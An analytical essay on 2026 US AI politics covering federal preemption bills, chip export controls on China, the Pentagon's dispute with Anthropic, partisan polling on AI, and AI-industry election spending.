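The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework had no legal force, so someone in Congress still had to write a bill that could attract votes from both parties.

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, developers of frontier models would have had to publish safety information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and deal with independent verification organisations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a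 safety group's complaint that this did too little. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She said it gave up protections for children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return". The draft does offer frontier rules in return, though someone who cares mainly about children or civil rights might reasonably give them no weight. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), the most favourable of the draft's critics,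 considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but still thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

The sponsors accepted this point and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The act's preemption clause covers only transparency, audits and incident reports, so states could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets frontier AI laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. But it forbids only "new" obligations, which leaves some doubt about whether it would preempt the duties those laws already impose.

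States would lose some power, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the penalties. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Some critics changed their minds, including Nat Purser, who had been worried by the June draft. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser called its successor "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", partly because of the narrower preemption.

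In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that even the narrower preemption clause had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Trahan moved towards such critics on 19 November by calling for a federal floor.

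The midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), but they can't pass most laws alone. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, estimated in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the party could hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Hickenlooper asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested considering a ban on self-improving systems. He didn't mention preemption, even though Colorado had just been through a fight over it.

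### The case for one rule and the case against

The argument for preemption is stronger than the moratorium's defeat suggests. Training separate frontier models for California and Texas would be expensive, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, and people elsewhere have no vote on it. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with problems like this. Courts may not solve this problem on their own. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

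State rules can also contradict each other. If one state required lenders to adjust an AI model that gave different results for different racial groups, and another forbade such adjustments, a lender operating in both states could not lawfully use the same model in both. More often the laws differ in their definitions, deadlines and forms, and a company can comply by following the strictest version of each.

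That still costs money, and each additional state law raises the cost, which is hardest on small firms. A company with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it complying with ten state laws if each cost $50,000.

The interstate commerce and small-firm arguments for overriding state laws apply to different laws. Frontier laws such as SB 53 regulate models that developers sell everywhere, which makes them a natural subject for Congress, but they spare small firms most of the cost. Laws on using AI in hiring or lending apply to small firms, but states have long regulated hiring and lending within their borders. The FRONTIER Act would override state frontier laws and leave the laws on using AI in place. It would therefore address the concern about interstate commerce but do little for a small business that uses AI to screen job applicants.

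Opponents of the moratorium objected that Congress offered no federal rule to replace the state laws. Supporters could answer that Congress would act once the states were out of the way, but its record isn't encouraging. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

A moratorium would also have removed the industry's best reason to accept a federal law, since companies that face a dozen state laws may welcome a single national one in their place. This seems the strongest argument against preempting state laws before Congress has passed national rules to replace them. The argument is weaker against the June draft, which limited preemption to three years, because companies would have had to return to Congress before then.

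### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, remarked that unions and child-safety groups could easily agree to oppose a ten-year moratorium because "it preempts everyone's favorite idea". He expected it to be much harder to unite them behind a particular law. A small example shows why. Suppose Congress has four options:

- **M**, a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them.
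- **S**, the status quo, in which states make the rules.
- **F**, a federal frontier-safety law that overrides some state laws.
- **C**, a federal law on jobs and children.

Three camps rank them as follows.

| Camp | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety movement | F | S | C | M |
| Populists | C | S | F | M |
| Tech Right | M | S | F | C |

The safety movement places C below S because a law on jobs and children could use up Congress's appetite for AI bills without touching frontier models. Populists place F below S because it would cost them some state laws and do nothing about the harms they care about. Now let the camps vote on each proposal against the status quo, with one vote per camp:

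- M loses to S by two to one, because the safety movement and the populists both prefer S.
- F loses to S by two to one, because the populists and the Tech Right both prefer S.
- C loses to S by two to one, because the safety movement and the Tech Right both prefer S.

Every camp prefers some other policy to the status quo, but the status quo survives every vote because a different pair of camps defends it each time. The two camps that defeated the moratorium formed a real alliance, but they would have split as soon as either proposed its own law.

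The result changes if state laws become so troublesome that the Tech Right prefers a federal frontier law to the status quo and ranks the options M, F, S, C. F then beats S by two to one, with only the populists against. F also beats M, which the other two camps rank last, and C, which only the populists prefer to F. State laws can therefore help produce a federal law by making the status quo worse for the industry. Trump's executive order may have had the opposite effect, because the Tech Right has less reason to settle for F if it expects the courts to give it something like M.

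The example's main simplification is that it gives the three camps equal weight. If the populists had more votes than the other two camps combined, C would win regardless of what the others wanted, which is roughly the future Leicht feared. Passing a law is also harder in Congress than in the example. A bill must pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, and a camp with enough allies at any one of these stages can block it.

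The safety movement and the populists might try to escape by combining C with frontier rules in a single bill that overrides no state laws. If both preferred that bill to the status quo, they could pass it by two to one. Leicht expected the Tech Right to attack the frontier clause, which few voters care about, and doubted that unions or child-safety groups would risk their own law to save it. In the example, the Tech Right could propose deleting the clause, and the populists might agree to get their bill through more quickly. That would leave C, which then loses to S. The safety movement could warn its allies of this, and they would have good reason to listen as long as they needed its votes, but Leicht worried that they would soon stop needing them.

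### The deal between the Tech Right and the safety movement

In autumn 2025 Dean Ball and then Leicht proposed a deal in which Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws and, in exchange, pass narrow but strong federal rules on frontier AI safety. Leicht argued that both sides had reason to make the deal soon, because voters were starting to worry about AI's effects on jobs and children. The Tech Right, in his view, was as strong as it would be for some time, and the safety movement would be a minor partner in any larger coalition against AI.

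One of Ball's main offers was to put SB 53's requirements into federal law. Leicht thought this was too little, since the safety movement seemed unlikely to lose SB 53 soon. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or some regulation of AI companies instead of individual models. In return, safety advocates would have to stop asking for extra clauses on present harms, because these would make the deal much less attractive to accelerationists.

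Leicht wanted the talks to begin in private, because a safety group that bargained with accelerationists and failed would have offended its allies for nothing. The more exposed organisations would never have to endorse the deal and could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it. Politicians often compromise this way, but such secrecy would have been strange for a movement whose main request to companies is transparency.

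Many safety advocates thought waiting would help them. AI was becoming less popular, Democrats might win the midterms, and the allies who had beaten the moratorium could beat it again. Leicht answered that a partisan bill would probably fail in the Senate anyway, and that January 2027, when the new Congress would meet, was a long way off at the rate AI was improving. Accelerationists had the president's support and a super PAC with more than $100 million, so they could hold out for preemption without accepting any safety rules. They could also object, as Ball himself had about other bills, that early rules are hard to undo.

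The deal also had to satisfy both camps, which left little room to negotiate over how many state AI laws Congress would override. Suppose the safety movement values a new federal frontier law at 4 points and would lose 10 points if Congress overrode every state AI law. It would then accept losing up to 40% of those laws. Suppose the Tech Right would lose 3 points from the frontier law and gain 10 if Congress overrode every state law. It would then insist on overriding at least 30%. Any figure between 30% and 40% suits both. But if the federal law only copies SB 53, the safety movement might value it at 1 point, because California already has those rules, and would accept losing no more than 10% of state laws. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Leicht thought Ball's offer needed more safety provisions in exchange for broad preemption.

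No deal came before the midterms. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, which Leicht said people generally saw as moderate. Leicht thought the choice persuaded safety advocates that the other side did not want a compromise. The exchange he and Ball had proposed reached Congress in 2026, but its terms kept shifting in the states' favor.

| Date | Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal rules in return |
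|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Autumn 2025 | Ball and Leicht's deal | Frontier laws and some others | SB 53's rules; Leicht would add testing or regulation of companies |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside verification |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on frontier developers in three areas | Yearly audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
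| November 2026 | Trahan's floor | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Much the same |

After some safety advocates refused to bargain in 2025, each later offer asked them to give up less, which supports their decision. But Leicht can point out that none of these offers has become law, and that developers released several generations of more capable models in the meantime. Which consideration matters more depends on how soon one expects a catastrophe that a federal law could have prevented.

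The midterms may have moved the Tech Right towards the second ranking in the example. It can hardly expect a moratorium from a Democratic Congress, and the executive order has not stopped states from passing laws. But it would gain almost nothing by supporting Trahan's floor, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. If Democrats want four or more Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, they will probably have to let the federal law override some state laws.

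## How national security changes the alliances

Supporters of preemption failed to get it into the annual defence bill in 2025. A year later, Congress was close to adding limits on AI chip sales to China to that year's bill. Republicans led the effort, days after Trump had helped Nvidia's Jensen Huang get his job back.

The military's use of AI also produced unusual alliances. When the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic in February 2026, some of the company's most capable defenders were people who oppose most AI regulation.

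### Selling chips to China

Sacks and Huang argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Engineers who train models on Nvidia's chips write software for those chips, and switching to another maker means rewriting much of it. If Washington bans the sales, they say, Chinese laboratories will buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei will spend the money on better chips to sell to the rest of the world. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Leicht adds that generous exports stop China from gaining influence by equipping other countries with AI. That is a good reason to sell chips to the Emirates, but it doesn't require selling any to China.

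Opponents of the sales answer that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else, so every chip helps them catch up. Traditional China hawks worry about Chinese weapons and surveillance, while the safety movement hopes a longer American lead would give laboratories time to be careful. Amodei, who in January 2026 compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, shares both concerns. His company also competes with Chinese laboratories and needs the same chips. Bannon and other populists want to cut China off from American technology, though some conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act.

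Who is right depends largely on how many more chips Huawei would sell if Nvidia couldn't sell to China. Suppose Nvidia sells China 100 chips, and each sale displaces a fraction d of a sale of an equally powerful Huawei chip. China's computing power then grows by 100 × (1 − d) chips. If Huawei has idle factories and lacks only customers, d is near 1, and China gains almost nothing while Huawei loses revenue. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, d is near 0, and China gains almost all 100. The second case has probably been closer to the truth, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. The dependence argument is stronger over ten years than over two, because revenue that Huawei loses now means fewer factories later.

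It also needs Beijing's cooperation. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, weeks after Washington had allowed the sales. China is determined to build its own chip industry, so it will presumably buy American chips only for as long as it needs them.

American policy on selching chips to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed this in July, after Huang lobbied Trump, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow the more powerful H200 as well, for 25%. Neither side's theory explains these fees. A share of the revenue is poor compensation if the chips endanger the country, and a fee discourages the sales that are supposed to make China dependent.

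Leicht warned in 2025 that removing the Tech Right might not bring the old limits back, because Huang had built his own relationships with the country's leaders and the economy had come to rely on Nvidia. Sacks left his post in March 2026, and the government kept allowing H200 sales case by case. But in November it closed a large gap that had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. Advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a licence since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to chips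 rented abroad.

### Which race accelerationists mean

Sacks opposed a 90-day review of new models because it would use up the American lead, yet he favours selling chips to China, which would help its laboratories catch up. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) similarly argue that the US government as a whole can't claim to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes" for China.

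Accelerationists reply that the race is for customers, and that a country wins it when the rest of the world uses its chips and models. On this view, light regulation at home and sales abroad serve the same end. The position is coherent, and it is unsurprising that believers in free markets want fewer trade barriers as well as fewer rules.

When Sacks opposes a three-month review, he measures the race in months. Moonshot estimates that losing access to rented chips would add at least six months to each release, twice the length of the review. Someone who measures the race this way should therefore worry more about the chips than about the review. Measuring it in customers could justify selling the chips, but then a three-month delay at home matters only if American companies lose sales. Moonshot's estimate may be wrong, and it covers only rented chips, not the sales that Sacks favours. But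 an accelerationist who wants to sell chips and avoid the review needs to explain why they measure the race differently in each case.

### Republicans against Nvidia

Congress has moved towards the hawks. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

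- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also limit remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and give those countries 150 days to align their own rules.

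The MATCH Act would strengthen the case for the chip ban, because Huawei would find it harder to replace the banned chips if it couldn't get the machines to make them. China has objected to the whole package since the summer, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Nvidia had resisted such limits for more than a year. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. In September 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions. By December Huang seemed to have changed his position. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained at a Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're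 for it". By then Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so a ban would cost it much less than before.

A scandal had also made Nvidia easier to oppose. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a business executive whom American authorities suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). Trump assured the board that Huang was not a security risk, and it reinstated him on 23 November. In CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China. He conceded at the hearing that smuggling was happening.

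Trump's support for Huang did not reassure Republican senators. Katie Britt of Alabama blamed Huang's mistakes on arrogance, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang raise profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's sales to China gave a common target to Warren, who distrusts large companies, and Banks, who distrusts China. Their alliance predated the scandal, as congressional leaders had been trying to add the three bills to the defence bill since July, but the scandal probably made reluctant Republicans more willing to join.

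### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with contract terms that the Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told Mounk that the Biden administration agreed in June 2024 to use Claude for classified work. The terms ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. Trump's Pentagon expanded the deal in July 2025 and kept both limits.

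That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI. Ball explained the second point to Mounk. The government needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can buy data about people from companies and analyse it freely. Until recently, it was too expensive to have analysts do this for ordinary citizens. AI agents could do the work for almost nothing, so the government could watch nearly everyone and still keep a promise to obey the law.

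*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, details the two sides' dealings. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats as essential a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

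Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice was much narrower, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic received it on 4 March. That day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a contract.

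Michael argued in writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Hegseth had labelled the company under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed.

| | Procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain law of 2018 |
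|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever the motive |
| Court | Federal judge in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two to one |
| Decision on the label | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

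The D.C. Circuit majority had a good answer to Anthropic's point about installed models, which was that the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. The court wrote that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the Pentagon tests each version before approving it, which should reveal at least some of the limits it fears. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

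The San Francisco court's explanation of the government's motive fits the whole episode better. A quarrel over military contracts can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop too. The judge, Rita Lin, also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

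### Ball's break with the administration

Ball helped write Trump's AI plan and opposes most AI regulation, but he attacked the administration within days in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He did partly agree with the Pentagon. He argued that a manufacturer may say a jet is not certified above a certain altitude, but that telling the military not to fly there is a policy decision, and companies probably shouldn't make those through contracts.

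Ball objected to the punishment. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and barred such terms from future ones, including those between contractors and their suppliers. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, the company would have lost cloud computing, chips and several large investors. Ball called the threat attempted "corporate murder" and an attack on private property, arguing that a company that can't refuse the government's terms doesn't really own its product. He also thought it would make investors and foreign customers wary of American AI, which would hurt an export programme he had worked on. And he found it odd for an administration that considers AI a normal technology to treat one supplier's terms as a national emergency.

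According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation, where he is a fellow, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic theologians, and TechNet and other industry associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity, although OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic.

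Most of Trump's devoted supporters applauded the designation, according to Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'*. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, also defended it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

### Principle, interest or loyalty

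Commercial interest predicts Nvidia's behaviour well. The company opposed export limits while it had H200 sales to protect and became friendlier to them once those sales had stopped. Commercial interest also explains the position of the industry associations, whose members could receive the same label. It does not predict the behaviour of the OpenAI and Google employees well, because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

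Ball and Cato are better examples of acting on principle, because they defended a company whose politics they mostly don't share against an administration that had given them much of what they wanted on AI. The China hawks who opposed Trump over chips also look principled, and Banks had been fighting Nvidia since before the scandal. The motives of the Republicans who turned on Huang in November are harder to judge, because opposing him had become safe by then.

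The applause for Hegseth may reflect loyalty to Trump or a sincere belief that elected officials should control the military. One way to tell would be to ask the same people about a Democratic president. Ball notes that contracts for Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, commonly restrict the countries where customers can use it. Someone who would let a Democratic defence secretary blacklist Musk's company over such a restriction is following a principle. This comparison isn't possible in either dispute, and the people who filed briefs or spoke at hearings may not be typical of their camps.

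The dispute also poses a problem for the safety movement. Many of its members want government to have more power over AI companies, but here the government used its power to demand fewer safeguards. They can consistently support government power and oppose this use of it if they care about the safeguards rather than who imposes them. Still, the FRONTIER Act would let a commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency, and Sanders's bill would give a new department far more control. Safety advocates who support such powers have to consider how Hegseth would have used them.

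## Whether AI is becoming a party issue

The disputes over chips and over Anthropic divided politicians and think tanks within each party. Voters in both parties also worry about AI. Republicans and Democrats differ only slightly when pollsters ask about the technology itself, but much more when pollsters ask about the people in charge of it.

### What voters think of AI

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults.

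While the total stayed flat, the parties moved in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that concern among Republicans had fallen from 59% in 2023 to 50% in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 people, while concern among Democrats had risen from 46% to 51%. The parties might have converged, or they might have been passing each other on the way to a new disagreement.

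The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys from 2026 in which nearly the same people answered the same questions. In the spring, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative. By the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans did. Democrats may now be slightly more pessimistic than Republicans, but with about 600 Democrats and 500 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is roughly seven points.

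The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Republicans are still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust also fell the most in the past year, from 41% to 35%.

Opinion moved fastest on data centres. Between the spring and summer surveys, the share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. People who answered both surveys shifted about as much as the full samples, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Opposition grew at least as quickly among Republicans as among Democrats, although the Republican president was promoting the industry.

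### Trust in the people in charge

In early 2026 two pollsters asked similar-sounding questions about AI regulation and found opposite party gaps. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans chose "too little". The second question partly measures what people think of Trump, because a Republican can want regulation and still think that his government has done enough of it.

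Pew's figures on confidence fit this explanation. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Doubts about American companies were almost equally common in both parties in 2024, but by February 2026 they were 12 percentage points more common among Democrats.

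The partisan gap is widest when a question names politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats but 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the narrowest on any of eight issues, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about ten points wider.

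| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2025) | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 36% | 41% | 5 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew, February 2026) | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew, February 2026) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
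| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (Annenberg, spring 2026) | 8% | 73% | 65 |

Specific rules divide voters less. Researchers at the University of Maryland found that 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions about people. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal government review of advanced models before release. According to the Star-Telegram, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured it. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order that made such reviews voluntary, which was evidently less than most Republican voters wanted.

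Cooperation with other countries is an exception. In May, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate with other governments on AI rules, while six in ten Republicans want it to act alone. The parties have disagreed about international agreements for decades, and that disagreement seems to have extended to AI. Safety advocates who want a treaty with China may therefore face a party divide over it before they face one over testing.

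Public opinion of companies can also split by party. In the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic's gap was one point, despite Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its products. Perhaps most people hadn't heard about the dispute, or perhaps a president's voters take more than a few months to turn against a company he opposes.

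### Four networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the Tech Right's main election network, copied the crypto super PAC Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, spending it against candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. Leading the Future announced about $100 million when it started in August 2025. According to Gage, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

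Public First started a few months later to oppose it and also has an arm for each party. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, but Sledge notes that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly try to defeat candidates rather than elect them. AI company employees and two unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups want to make the AI industry's money a liability for anyone who takes it.

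The campaign finance tracker that Gage uses labels Leading the Future "pro-innovation" and the other three "pro-safety". The second label covers both an Anthropic-backed network and groups that think the problem is who controls AI. Public First wants Republicans to win if they support rules on frontier models, while Tomorrow Together wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. An effective Republican ally of Public First would hinder that plan. "Pro-innovation" is misleading too, since nobody at Anthropic would say the company opposes innovation.

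Alliance for a Better Future is no easier to label, since Gage and The American Conservative assign it to different camps. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement supports Gage's view that the group is an ally of the Tech Right, at least in what it tells voters.

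### Who won in November 2026

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier nominee.

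After that, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists the November results that Gage reports, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida | Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate; Aaron Flint (R), Montana; Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina |
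| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D), Colorado; Brian Poindexter (D), Ohio; Bob Brooks (D), Pennsylvania; Scott Wiener (D), California; Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | Carlos De La Cruz (R) and Alex Mealer (R), Texas; Rhett Marques (R), Alabama; Scott Singer (R), Florida |
| Guardrails Alliance (targets who lost) | Jon Husted (R), Ohio Senate; Flint (R); Buckhout (R); Jay Feely (R), Arizona; Jimmy Gomez (D), California | None |
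| Tomorrow Together (targets who lost) | Husted (R); Roger Marshall (R), Kansas Senate; Juan Ciscomani (R), Arizona; Tom Barrett (R), Michigan; Derrick Van Orden (R), Wisconsin; Rob Bresnahan (R), Pennsylvania | None |

Gage says that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but she also records that Moskowitz, whom the accelerationist network backed, won a Florida seat that was not safe. He beat Singer, whom Public First supported, in a direct contest between the two networks. White's figures also show that Leading the Future spent its money for Buckhout on her primary, which she won, rather than on the general election.

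Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 measures in ten states, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The 27 included five full bans and 12 partial ones, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

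These ballot measures carry no party label, which makes them a useful check on the polls. But the places that voted on them aren't representative of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

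### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of how much AI money went into the elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI-focused super PACs, as of 6 November |
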